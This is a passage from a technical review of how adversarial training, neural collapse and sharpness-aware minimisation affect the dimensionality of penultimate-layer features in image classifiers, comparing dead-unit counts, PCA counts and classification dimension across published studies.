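Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, studied VGG-19, an older convolutional network whose final classifier takes 512 features as input, on CIFAR-10. They found that adversarial training sets more feature activations to zero than ordinary training does, in line with the MNIST count. They don't report how many units are dead, and a unit that outputs zero on many images may still fire on others. They also ranked the units of adversarially trained networks by how much each would have to change to alter the label. The ranking stopped predicting anything useful after about 400 of the 512 units, and the remaining hundred or so had almost no variance across the dataset. Units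 that vary this little add almost nothing to the effective dimension, even if their output isn't zero.

They then trained a network with a penalty that stops any one unit from having much influence on the logits. Nearly all its units were active, and PGD fooled it on 49.5% of images, against 50.7% for the adversarially trained network. But an attack on 16 individual units succeeded on 66.9% of images against the penalised network and 47.9% against the adversarially trained one. The PGD result therefore overstated the penalised network's robustness, and is weak evidence that a network can be equally robust without losing units. The penalty also rewards the network for spreading each decision over many units, so it isn't surprising that they stay active.

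All these counts depend on a sample of images, and a unit that is inactive on 10,000 test images might be active on another. *Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks* (Kumar, Serra and Ramalingam, 2019) removes this uncertainty by solving an optimisation problem for each ReLU to find the largest weighted sum that any valid input could produce. If this maximum is zero or less, the unit is stably inactive and can be deleted without changing the network's function. In MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 50 to 500 units, more than 40% of the hidden units were stably inactive, and the share hardly changed with width.

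This result doesn't clearly confirm the 39% that Shafahi and colleagues found, even though the share is similar and the method is stricter. Kumar and colleagues counted units in both hidden layers, and they always combined adversarial training with an $\ell_1$ penalty on the absolute size of the first-layer weights, which drives many of them to zero. They didn't use adversarial training alone because Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, had found that the combination works better. Xiao and colleagues also report that adversarial training by itself makes weights sparser, so it may account for some of the inactive units. But they wanted units that keep the same state under every permitted perturbation of a given image, which makes robustness easier to prove. Such a unit can still be on for one image and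 off for another, so counting these units doesn't give the number of dead ones.

Kumar and colleagues also compared regularisers on very small networks. In a network of 45 hidden units, the number of stably inactive units rose from 1 without regularisation to 17 with adversarial training and the $\ell_1$ penalty, while accuracy fell from 89.62% to 51.08%. In a network of 40 hidden units, the number rose from 1 to 12 and accuracy fell from 93.92% to 51.40%. Several other small networks failed to train at all with this combination. These results are harder to trust because poor training may explain many of the inactive units.

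Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, found what looks like the opposite effect. Each channel of a convolutional layer outputs a grid of values called a feature map, and they call a map densely active on an image if at least 95% of its values exceed a threshold. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, adversarially trained networks had more maps that were densely active on every image, and larger training attacks usually increased the number further. This doesn't directly contradict the MNIST count, because a network can have more units that are always on and also more that are always off, and Carletti and colleagues counted only the former. Still, "adversarial training deactivates units" is a poor general description of its effect.

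They still conclude that the networks have less effective capacity, because the active maps duplicate one another. They grouped maps whose cosine similarity on an image exceeded 0.95 and treated the number of groups as the effective number of channels. Adversarially trained networks had more maps in shared groups. If the same thing happens in the penultimate layer, its dimension could fall while its number of active units rises. A count of inactive units would then wrongly suggest that the dimension had risen.

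The redundancy measure also has problems. Cosine similarity without centring is high for any two maps that are positive nearly everywhere. Two statistically independent maps pass the 0.95 threshold if the standard deviation of each is less than about 23% of its mean, so some of the extra redundancy may only reflect the extra density. The measure also compares maps within one image at a time, so two maps that highlight the same region of every image count as duplicates, even if one responds strongly to red objects and the other to large ones. Many networks average each map into a single number before the final classifier, and the averages of these two maps would vary separately from image to image and span two dimensions.

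Another experiment by Carletti and colleagues bears on whether adversarially trained networks ignore exploitable features. They froze the feature extractor of an adversarially trained network and retrained only the final linear classifier on clean images. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained against large perturbations, clean accuracy rose from 59.25% to 67.69%, and accuracy under attack fell from 22.85% to 8.71%. The penultimate layer still held features that were useful on clean images and easy to attack, but the original classifier made little use of them. Counting the layer's inactive units would not reveal this.

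## Neural collapse in standard and adversarially trained classifiers

Any claim that adversarial training shrinks the feature space needs a comparison with ordinary training, which can itself leave a classifier with only about as many feature dimensions as there are classes if it runs long enough. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) described the state that such networks approach and named it neural collapse. It develops in the terminal phase of training, which begins once the network classifies essentially every training image correctly and continues while the optimiser pushes the loss towards zero.

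### The four properties

Let $\mu_c$ be the mean feature vector of class $c$, $\mu_G$ the mean over all training images and $C$ the number of classes. Papyan and colleagues observed four trends:

1. The feature vectors of each class gather at the class mean $\mu_c$ (variability collapse).
2. The centred class means $\mu_c-\mu_G$ become equally long, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches $-\frac{1}{C-1}$. No set of $C$ vectors can all be further apart in angle than this. The shape is a simplex: an equilateral triangle for three classes, a regular tetrahedron for four.
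3. The rows of the final classifier's weight matrix $W$ line up with the centred class means.
4. The classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to the feature vector.

They also proved that the nearest-mean rule and the alignment of $W$ follow from variability collapse and the simplex, provided the final classifier is optimal for its features. The experiments covered three architectures and seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, with equal numbers of images per class and no data augmentation.

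### Why C class means span C − 1 dimensions

When the classes are equally large, the centred class means sum to zero. Each one is therefore minus the sum of the others, so together they span at most $C-1$ dimensions. A simplex fills all of these equally. If the centred means have length 1, their matrix of inner products has 1 on the diagonal and $-\frac{1}{C-1}$ everywhere else, which is

$$\frac{C}{C-1}\Big(I-\frac1C\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big).$$

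The vector of ones has eigenvalue 0, and every vector perpendicular to it has eigenvalue $\frac{C}{C-1}$. That gives $C-1$ equal non-zero eigenvalues.

With ten classes and 512 units, full collapse gives the feature covariance matrix nine equal nonzero eigenvalues and 503 zeros. The rank, effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank are all 9. Reaching 95% of the variance also takes nine principal components, because eight hold only 89%. Without centring, the overall mean usually adds a tenth dimension. These measures don't determine the number of active units, which could be ten or all 512.

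With ten classes, neural collapse leads to features that span nine dimensions, but a linear classifier can work with fewer. For example, it can separate ten class means spaced evenly around a circle, which occupy only two dimensions. *CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026), a study of regularisers based on collapse, cites theoretical work in which some regularised models are biased towards solutions of lower rank. With many classes, the simplex may not fit in the feature space. The 1,000 ImageNet classes would need 999 dimensions, but ResNet-18's final feature layer has 512 units.

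Real networks do not collapse fully, so their effective dimension depends on where the remaining variance lies. The total covariance of the features is the sum of a between-class part $\Sigma_B$, the covariance of the class means, and a within-class part $\Sigma_W$. The usual measure of variability collapse is $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger)$, sometimes divided by $C$. The pseudoinverse $\Sigma_B^\dagger$ inverts $\Sigma_B$ along the directions in which the class means differ and is zero along all others. With ten classes, the measure therefore excludes within-class variance in 503 of the 512 directions.

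Some calculated cases show how much this matters:

| Ten classes, 512 units | $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger)$ | Participation ratio | PCA count at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full collapse | 0 | 9.0 | 9 |
| 5% of variance within classes, spread evenly over all directions | 0.008 | 10.0 | 9 |
| 10% of variance within classes, spread evenly over all directions | 0.018 | 11.1 | 256 |
| 5% of each class's images sit exactly at other classes' means | 1.09 | 9.0 | 9 |

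Raising the share of evenly spread within-class variance from 5% to 10% multiplies the PCA count by 28, while the collapse measure stays tiny and the participation ratio hardly changes. In the last row, about 11% of the variance is within classes, but all of it lies in the nine directions of the simplex, so the PCA count returns to 9 even though the collapse measure is sixty times larger than in the row above. An even spread is an extreme assumption, and real within-class variance probably favours some directions, but the collapse measure still does not determine the PCA count.

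### How close ordinary networks come

The standard theory of collapse leaves out most of the network. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) treats each image's feature vector as a free variable that the optimiser sets directly. Alqithami notes that every global minimum of regularised cross-entropy in this model has the simplex structure. Roughly, variation within a class makes the features larger without separating the classes any better, so a penalty on feature size removes it.

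Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, point out that practical networks typically don't reach exact collapse, for example because the last layers can't arbitrarily rearrange intermediate features that are far from collapsed. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that networks collapse under stochastic gradient descent and Adam but not under AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. With realistic training lengths, the usual measures of collapse level off at small non-zero values, which can look like collapse in networks that would never reach it.

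*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) followed a ResNet-50 on two image datasets and the language model BERT on two text datasets, and found no strong evidence of collapse even after more than three times the standard number of training steps. So the nine-dimensional baseline suits a CIFAR-10 classifier trained far past zero error, such as the ResNet-18 in which Andriushchenko and colleagues counted about ten components, but it would be wrong to assume it for every standard network.

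### Low rank and small margins

Nar and colleagues observed something similar a year before neural collapse was named. Their two-class network trained with momentum had rank-2 features. Two collapsed classes span one dimension if the features are centred and two if they are not, so this rank is either the minimum or one above it. The networks trained with Adam or batch normalisation used about 20 components, so their features were low-rank but well short of collapse.

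Nar and colleagues begin their explanation with a simplified case in which the penultimate layer is linear and its weights start at zero. Each gradient step adds to these weights a matrix whose columns are multiples of the final classifier's weight vector. That vector keeps its initial direction throughout training, so the features stay at rank 1. Real networks start from random weights and use ReLUs, so they also ran the experiment.

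They then argue that low rank leads to small margins, where the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. Suppose the features of both classes lie in a flat subspace, so that along each perpendicular direction $r_k$ every feature vector has the same value $\Delta_k$. These directions say nothing about the class, and the best boundary ignores them. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy doesn't, because each update adds multiples of the feature vectors themselves and not of the differences between classes. The weight vector picks up a component $B\Delta_k$ along each $r_k$, where $B$ is the learned bias, and this tilts the boundary towards the data. If $\gamma$ is the best possible margin, the margin that training reaches is at most

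$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{\gamma^2}+B^2\sum_k\Delta_k^2}}.$$

Features that span fewer dimensions are constant along more directions, which adds terms to the sum. Nar and colleagues conclude that a poor margin becomes more likely as the dimension falls.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because $B$ also depends on the $\Delta_k$. With one feature vector per class, at $(11,\Delta)$ and $(9,\Delta)$, the best possible margin is 1, and solving the problem gives $B=-10/(1+\Delta^2)$. The margin is 0.20 at $\Delta=1$, but 0.71 at $\Delta=10$ and 0.995 at $\Delta=100$, because a large constant coordinate can replace the bias while needing only a small weight. Low rank therefore allows a small margin but does not force one. Neural collapse, for example, combines low rank with a good margin, because the boundaries lie midway between class means that are as far apart as their length permits.

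A large margin between features also doesn't guarantee a large margin between images. Nar and colleagues trained with a loss that provably gives linear classifiers the largest margin, but it didn't produce a large margin in pixel space. One reason they give is that the network was free to turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in the features. The recent paper *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility in Neural Networks* also attributes fragility to compression, and derives that when inputs have $d$ dimensions, a network's robustness can be only $1/\sqrt d$ of an optimal classifier's.

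### What an attack does to a collapsed network

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested whether adversarial attacks disrupt the simplex. They trained VGG and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with three runs per setting. They trained on the CIFAR sets for 400 epochs, well after training accuracy reached 100%. The main attack used ten PGD steps and could change each pixel by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. They tracked all four properties of neural collapse on clean training images, images with Gaussian noise and attacked images.

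In the standard networks, the clean features collapsed as expected. Gaussian noise weakened the collapse slightly, and the attack destroyed it. When the attacked features were grouped by their true class, each class no longer gathered at a point and the class means no longer formed a simplex.

Much of the structure reappeared when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by the label the network now gave them. Each group's mean pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of that wrong class, with a deviation that was small compared with the 96.4° between any two class means. They call this cluster leaping. The result isn't obvious, because the attack only raises the loss on the correct class and could have moved the features anywhere the correct logit is low.

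Untargeted attacks favour some wrong classes over others, but the simplex is defined for balanced classes, so the researchers also ran targeted attacks that pushed each class towards the next. All of these attacks succeeded. The group means were again equally spaced in angle but unequal in length, and the features within each group stayed scattered.

At the level of class means, the attack moves features between positions the network already uses, so it needs no new dimensions. A network whose effective feature dimensionality is near the minimum of nine can still have 0% accuracy under attack.

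This seems to conflict with Papyan and colleagues, who listed robustness among the benefits of collapse. They tested 100 images per network with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change to a test image that alters its label. The required change, as a fraction of the image's norm, grew during the terminal phase by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245, so a few networks must account for most of the average gain. Both findings can be true, since the networks became harder to fool than at zero training error but PGD still fooled them every time.

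### PGD training and TRADES

Adversarial training with PGD also produced collapse. Su and colleagues trained networks until they classified every clean and perturbed training image correctly, and found that each set of features formed a simplex and that the two simplices coincided. The angle between matching class means grew early in training, when clean clusters had begun to form and attacks could push images out of them, then fell towards zero. The perturbed features were more scattered around the vertices than the clean ones, and within-class variance was higher than in standard networks.

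TRADES gave a different geometry. PGD training computes the loss on perturbed images only, whereas TRADES adds two terms:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x),y)+\beta\,L_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(x),f(\bar x)).$$

The cross-entropy term rewards the right label on the clean image $x$. The other term penalises any difference between the predicted probabilities for $x$ and its perturbed version $\bar x$. The parameter $\beta$, here 6, sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Su and colleagues reduced both terms to zero but saw no collapse. On both clean and perturbed images, the collapse measures were roughly ten times larger than after PGD training, and the class means did not approach a simplex. The same contrast appeared on the other two datasets, and they conclude that robust classification doesn't require collapse.

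They don't explain why TRADES and PGD training differ. Knowing that a network was adversarially trained isn't enough to determine its feature geometry, so a dimension count from a TRADES network may not carry over to a PGD-trained one. The tenfold gap also doesn't imply a tenfold difference in dimension, because the measure ignores variance outside the span of the class means.

Measured collapse also depends on which images are used and when training stops. On test images, collapse was weaker under both robust methods than under standard training, and accuracy under attack was below 40%, so the features of attacked test images could hardly cluster by class. Both methods also showed robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images declines as training continues. Anyone who keeps an earlier, more robust checkpoint may therefore be comparing a network that hasn't reached the terminal phase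 with a standard network that has.

Within-class variability falls from layer to layer in both standard and adversarially trained networks, but more slowly in the latter. In the early layers of standard networks, clean and attacked images clustered about equally well, and a nearest-mean classifier on those layers got around 40% of the attacked images right. The disorder that an attack creates in the penultimate layer is therefore largely absent from the early layers.

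### Little room to fall, much room to rise

A ten-class standard classifier with a PCA count near nine can't lose many more dimensions without bringing its class means closer together in angle. A regulariser that interferes with collapse can easily raise the count, even if the network tells the classes apart in the same way. When an experiment finds 12 components after standard training and 143 after adversarial training, the gap is partly due to the low count that collapse produces in the standard network. The same lower limit restricts how far SAM can reduce the rank of the final layer. Label smoothing and weight decay can also shift the baseline count by changing how completely a network collapses.

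Adversarial training could raise the count without adding new kinds of variation. Cao, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Prevalence of simplex compression in adversarial deep neural networks*, found across many models and datasets that the simplex gets smaller under adversarial training, and more so as the permitted perturbation grows. "Compression" here means that the class means get shorter. Shrinking every feature by the same factor would leave all the variance-based counts unchanged. But suppose that 5% of the variance is initially within classes, spread evenly over 512 directions, and the simplex shrinks by 30% while the scatter around its vertices stays the same. The 95% PCA count then rises from 9 to 249. Cao and colleagues' result makes this mechanism plausible, but confirming it would require separate measurements of $\Sigma_B$ and $\Sigma_W$. A smaller simplex would also fit the narrower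 logit gaps that Shafahi and colleagues measured after adversarial training.

Other recent work imposes the geometry to try to improve robustness. *3D-ANC* (2025) bases a defence for 3D point-cloud classifiers on the simplex because it maximises the angular separation between classes. However, compact features on clean data aren't sufficient for robustness, because penalising clean features doesn't constrain where the network maps nearby inputs. Alqithami penalised the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 60% of the training images labelled, this penalty raised clean accuracy by just under two percentage points. In separate tests, accuracy was near zero under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, at the same perturbation size that Su and colleagues used.

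With ten classes, $\Sigma_B$ has rank at most nine under any training method, because the centred class means span at most nine dimensions. A 95% PCA count above nine therefore requires more than 5% of the variance to lie within classes, in $\Sigma_W$. The count doesn't show whether that variance is scatter that training failed to remove or encodes properties the labels don't require, such as colour or pose.

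## Principal components in adversarially trained image classifiers

In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial examples and counted the principal components that hold 95% of the variance in the 512-unit penultimate layer. The count was 12 for the standard network and 143, far above nine, for the adversarially trained one. This looks like the reverse of the MNIST result, where adversarial training left about 400 units inactive and Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the dimension had fallen.

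### From 12 components to 143

Ramesh and colleagues report the count as a side result in a paper about choosing training data. They rank images by how strongly the loss responds to changes in their pixels, averaged over training. Networks trained only on "easy" images, for which this response is weak, often withstand attacks better than networks trained on other subsets of the same size. To see how adversarial training changes the features, they trained a network with TRADES, using ten PGD steps and perturbations of up to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

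Ramesh and colleagues first drew two-dimensional maps of the features with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. In the standard network, the easy images formed clear clusters around the class centres. The clusters were much less distinct after adversarial training, which they took as a sign that the feature space doesn't reduce well to a few dimensions. The maps are weak evidence for this, and the PCA count is better. The clusters would also blur if some images of one class landed at another class's mean, even though the features would still span only nine dimensions.

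Ramesh and colleagues interpret the rise to 143 as a tendency of adversarially trained models "to consume more of the parameter space", and connect it with Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust networks need more capacity. But the count measures how many dimensions the features span, not how many parameters the network uses, and a network can use all its weights to produce features that span nine dimensions.

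The two networks also differ in more than the adversarial examples:

| Setting | Standard training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 300 | 100 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| Batch size | 200 | 128 |
| Learning rate | gradual (cosine) decay | cut tenfold at epochs 75 and 90 |
| Components for 95% of variance | 12 | 143 |

The standard network had three times as long to approach the nine-dimensional limit, which matters because neural collapse develops late in training. A standard network trained on the TRADES schedule would show how much of the gap this explains, but Ramesh and colleagues don't report one. They also give only one count for each method and don't say how much it varies between runs.

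A small change in the features can raise the PCA count twelvefold. In the earlier example of a simplex with evenly spread within-class variance, the 95% count rises from 12 to 143 when the within-class share of variance rises from 5.12% to 6.93%, while the participation ratio rises only from 10.0 to 10.4. Real within-class variance is less evenly spread, so the actual change in its share was probably larger than two percentage points, but most of the 143 components could still be low-variance directions.

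### Units and components in the same networks

Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (*Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, 2021) counted both units and components, so their results are the most direct test of whether the two counts vary together. Their method, AFD, trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the features of clean images from those of attacked images. The feature extractor learns to produce features that the discriminator can't tell apart but that still support classification. Bashivan and colleagues expected features that are insensitive to attacks to occupy fewer dimensions, and compared AFD with natural training, PGD adversarial training and TRADES.

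All the networks were ResNet-18s, with 64 units in the penultimate layer for MNIST and 512 for the other datasets. In the table below, "units" are those with a non-zero output on at least one test image, and "components" are the principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance on the test set.

| Training | MNIST: units | MNIST: components | CIFAR-10: units | CIFAR-10: components | CIFAR-100: units | CIFAR-100: components |
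|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 64 | 9 | 512 | 70 | 512 | 376 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 64 | 9 | 512 | 75 | 512 | 440 |
| TRADES | 64 | 14 | 512 | 70 | 512 | 339 |
| AFD | 28 | 9 | 389 | 12 | 511 | 304 |

Neither PGD training nor TRADES made any units inactive, even on MNIST. This only partly conflicts with the 400 inactive units, because the criteria differ. ResNet-18 averages each feature map into one number before the final classifier, so a unit counts as inactive here only if its whole map is zero on every test image. A unit that responds faintly to one corner of one image counts as active, but it would appear effectively inactive in the summed activations that Shafahi and colleagues plotted. Their layer was also sixteen times as wide and may have had more redundant units.

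The component counts are harder to reconcile with those of Ramesh and colleagues. For standard training, a single network could have 12 components at 95% of the variance and 70 at 99%. For TRADES, the counts are 143 at 95% and 70 at 99%, which cannot both come from one network because reaching 99% of the variance takes at least as many components as reaching 95%. The architecture, dataset and loss are the same and the perturbation limits are nearly the same, so the remaining possible causes are the training schedule, the weight decay and the images used for the count. Bashivan and colleagues first cut the learning rate at epoch 150, long after the other TRADES network had finished training. They counted components on test images, while Ramesh and colleagues don't specify which images they used.

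The comparison by Bashivan and colleagues also looks better matched, since they report one batch size and one weight decay for all their networks. On CIFAR-10, the number of components rose by five with PGD training and did not change with TRADES. On CIFAR-100, it rose by 64 with PGD training and fell by 37 with TRADES. They give no error bars, so some of these differences could be chance, but adversarial training does not generally produce a twelvefold expansion.

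The small changes on CIFAR-10 partly reflect a high baseline. The naturally trained network here had 70 components at the 99% threshold, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues counted about ten in a standard ResNet-18, so this network was apparently much further from collapse. If adversarial training tends to leave a network with about 70 components, it will seem to expand the feature space when the naturally trained baseline has ten components, but not when it has 70.

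On CIFAR-10, AFD removed 24% of the units and 83% of the components. On MNIST, it removed more than half the units but no components, and on CIFAR-100, it removed one unit and 72 components. The change in the number of units was therefore an inaccurate estimate of the change in dimension on all three datasets.

The AFD figures are uncertain because the main text gives 6, 9 and 76 components for the three datasets, while the table gives 9, 12 and 304, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. For CIFAR-100, AFD shrank the feature space by four fifths according to the text, but by only a fifth according to the table. The low count on CIFAR-10 came without a clear gain in robustness. Under AutoAttack, two variants of AFD had accuracies of 34.46% and 37.33%, compared with 36.14% for PGD training and 43.48% for TRADES.

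### The components that the classifier needs

A count of principal components includes all variation in the features, whether or not it affects the predicted class. Huang and colleagues instead measured the classification dimension of four adversarially trained networks. All were WRN-28-10s, wide residual networks with 640 penultimate units, trained on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss and the usual perturbation limit of 8.

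The networks differ in how they use a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate images by removing noise. Two were trained on extra images generated by such a model, and two were trained with an additional loss that aligns the classifier's features with the diffusion model's activations. For each training image, the classifier processes the attacked version and the frozen diffusion model processes a slightly noisy version. A small auxiliary network predicts the diffusion model's activations from the classifier's features, and the loss falls as the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual activations rises.

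The classification dimension here is the smallest number $k$ of top principal components that recovers 99% of the clean accuracy. The robust version is the $k$ that gives the highest accuracy when the features of attacked images are projected onto the top $k$ components of the clean images' features.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Classification dimension | Dimension with the best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
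| Adversarial training | 14 | 9 |
| With diffusion-feature alignment | 42 | 22 |
| With synthetic images | 11 | 11 |
| With both | 15 | 23 |

The first column gives a nearly sufficient number of components and the second gives the optimal number, so the second can be larger or smaller than the first. The table doesn't include a standard network, so it can't show whether adversarial training itself raises or lowers the classification dimension. Feng and colleagues found 149 components for a standard ResNet-18, but that network separates 1,000 classes, so it isn't a suitable comparison.

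Huang and colleagues conclude that synthetic images concentrate the predictive information in fewer components, perhaps because these images are easier to classify than real ones. They think alignment leads the network to use more of its dimensions for robust features. Both additions made networks more robust in their main experiments, although synthetic images lowered the classification dimension and alignment raised it.

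The rise from 14 to 42 could also come from the order in which the method takes components. The predicted class depends only on differences between logits, and the differences between the ten rows of $W$ span at most nine directions, so projecting the features onto those directions would preserve every prediction in any of the four networks. The classification dimension can exceed nine because the method takes components in order of variance, and the highest-variance components needn't be the ones the classifier uses.

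Alignment could change how the principal components rank by variance. The diffusion model's activations differ between images of the same class, so the additional loss encourages features that also differ within a class. If 28 new directions have more variance than the lowest-variance direction the classifier needs, the classification dimension rises from 14 to 42 even though the classifier still uses the same information. The table is consistent with both this explanation and the one Huang and colleagues prefer. One could test this by removing the aligned network's 42 components one at a time and checking which affect accuracy.

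### Why robust accuracy rises and then falls

Clean accuracy rises towards its full value as $k$ increases. In the robust network that Huang and colleagues plot, accuracy under attack first rises and then falls as more components are added. They suggest that attacks may disproportionately exploit the less important components.

The logit gap shows how this could happen. Let $c_i$ be an image's coordinate along component $i$, $\delta_i$ the amount by which the attack shifts that coordinate, and $a_i$ the effect of the component on the gap between the correct class $y$ and a rival $j$. With $k$ components, and leaving out the constant bias terms,

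$$z_y-z_j=\sum_{i\le k}a_i\,(c_i+\delta_i).$$

The leading components have large clean coordinates and supply most of the evidence for the correct class. The later ones have small clean coordinates because PCA chooses them so that clean images hardly vary along them. PCA does not limit $\delta_i$, however, because it was fitted without the attacked images.

Suppose each of the first nine components adds 0.5 to the gap on the clean image, and the attack reduces that contribution by 0.3. Each later component adds 0.001, and the attack reduces that by 0.010. With nine components, the gap under attack is 1.8 and the prediction is correct. Each further component lowers the gap by 0.009, so the predicted label flips once more than 209 are used, and with all 640 the gap is −3.9. On the clean image, the later components only raise the gap from 4.5 to 5.1, so they barely affect clean accuracy even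 though they change the prediction under attack.

Two earlier studies give some support for this picture, though neither examined the penultimate layer of a robust network. *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) examined the first convolutional layer of a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The distance between clean and adversarial features grew steadily as the variance of the components fell. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) analysed perturbations along the principal components of the data. Most of the perturbation lay outside the top components, which hold the first 70% of the variance. But it did not grow steadily as variance fell, since the middle group, between 70% and 99%, contributed the most per component and the lowest-variance components contributed little.

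The explanation probably doesn't carry over to standard networks. Su and colleagues found that attacks on a collapsed network move features close to the mean of a wrong class. This movement is along the nine directions that separate the class means, so dropping the later components wouldn't undo it. Attacks on a robust network move features less, so many small contributions from later components can decide the borderline cases.

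Accuracy at the peak may also overstate how robust the nine-component version would be as a defence. Huang and colleagues describe projecting the features of adversarial images, which suggests that the attack targeted the full network and the projection came afterwards. An attacker who knew about the projection could concentrate on the remaining components. The optimum of 9 might also shift if the attack were recomputed for each $k$.

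### More components but less diverse features

Huang and colleagues also compared standard and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with two measures from Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. Both start by scaling every feature vector to length 1, which places it on the surface of a sphere. Uniformity describes how evenly the vectors cover that surface. If $u(x)$ is the scaled feature vector of image $x$, the uniformity loss is

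$$L_{\text{uniform}}=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[e^{-t\|u(x)-u(x')\|^2}\big],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independently drawn images and $t$ is a positive constant. Lower values mean a more even spread. The exponential is there for a reason: an average of squared distances would give its best score to any distribution centred on zero, including one with half the vectors at each pole. Wang and Isola prove that only the perfectly even distribution minimises their version.

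The other measure, alignment, is the average distance between the features of two related images. Wang and Isola pair two random alterations of one picture, such as different crops, while Huang and colleagues pair an image with its adversarial version. Good alignment here means an attack moves the features only a little.

Adversarial training improved alignment but made the features less uniform. Huang and colleagues interpret the drop in uniformity as a loss of feature diversity, and see it as a sign that it is difficult to be robust and preserve varied features at once. The diffusion model's features were more uniform than the standard network's and less sensitive to attacks, so they chose them as a target. But diverse features alone don't make a suitable target. Training on ImageNet failed within a few epochs when they instead used features from three other pretrained image models (DINOv3,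 MAE and CLIP).

Better alignment doesn't guarantee better robustness either. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compared three kinds of adversarial training on MNIST and measured how far attacks displaced the penultimate-layer features. Ranking the defences by feature stability could reverse their ranking by accuracy under attack.

The shrinking simplex that Cao and colleagues found can lower uniformity while raising the PCA count, although these changes seem contradictory. In the earlier example, a 30% shrinkage with unchanged within-class scatter raised the 95% PCA count from 9 to 249. The same shrinkage makes the feature vectors point in more similar directions. If the overall mean and each centred class mean have length 1 before the shrinkage, and the overall mean is perpendicular to the centred class means, the uniformity loss at $t=2$ worsens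 from about −1.70 to −1.28.

Uniformity and the PCA count diverge because only PCA subtracts the overall mean. Uniformity depends heavily on the angles between classes, while the PCA count responds to low-variance directions that barely affect those angles. Huang and colleagues don't report the size of the simplex or the within-class variance, so it is unknown whether this happened in the networks they measured.

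### Spread variance and concentrated class information

The 143 components found in one study and the 14 found in another are compatible if adversarial training leaves variance spread over many directions while the classifier relies on about a dozen. Nobody has measured both numbers in one network, so this remains an inference. Both studies used CIFAR-10, TRADES and the same perturbation limit, but one used a ResNet-18 with 512 penultimate units and the other a WRN-28-10 with 640, trained with weight averaging and more weight decay. The difference between the two TRADES-trained ResNet-18s shows how much the PCA count can vary within one architecture.

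This inference is easy to check by projecting the features of the 143-component network onto their top 14 or so components. If the inference is right, clean accuracy should hardly change. If accuracy instead kept rising as more components were included, up to 100, the extra variance would be helping classification, and the claim that robust networks use more of the feature space would look much stronger.

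The inactive units are consistent with this account, since roughly 600 units in the MNIST layer stayed active, far more than are needed to represent 143 dimensions.

"Class information" here means only the information that the trained classifier uses, because the classification dimension depends on that and not on everything the features contain. When Carletti and colleagues froze an adversarially trained network's features and retrained its final classifier, the new classifier used information that the original had left largely unused. Some of the variance beyond the first dozen components could be information of this kind, useful on clean images but easy to attack, which adversarial training would discourage a classifier from using.

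## Sharpness-aware minimisation and the loss of feature rank

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours weights that keep the loss low when the weights themselves change slightly, whereas adversarial training favours those that keep it low when the inputs do. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SAM lowers the PCA count in residual networks, vision transformers and image–text models. This effect is more consistent than that of adversarial training. In the residual networks, however, the reduction appears in intermediate layers, and with ten classes it is absent from the penultimate layer by the end of training.

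### Perturbing the weights

Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced SAM in 2020 to improve accuracy on new images, not robustness to attack. It rests on an older hypothesis that a solution generalises better if it lies in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely raise it. SAM minimises the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal I}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\ell_i(\theta+\epsilon).$$

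Here $\mathcal I$ is a random batch of training images and $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$. Adversarial training perturbs each image separately, whereas SAM applies a single perturbation $\epsilon$ to all the network's weights for the whole batch.

The inner maximisation is too expensive to solve, so SAM replaces it with a single step of normalised gradient ascent. If $L_t$ is the average loss on the batch at step $t$, the update is

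$$\epsilon_t=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_t(\theta_t)}{\|\nabla L_t(\theta_t)\|_2},\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L_t(\theta_t+\epsilon_t).$$

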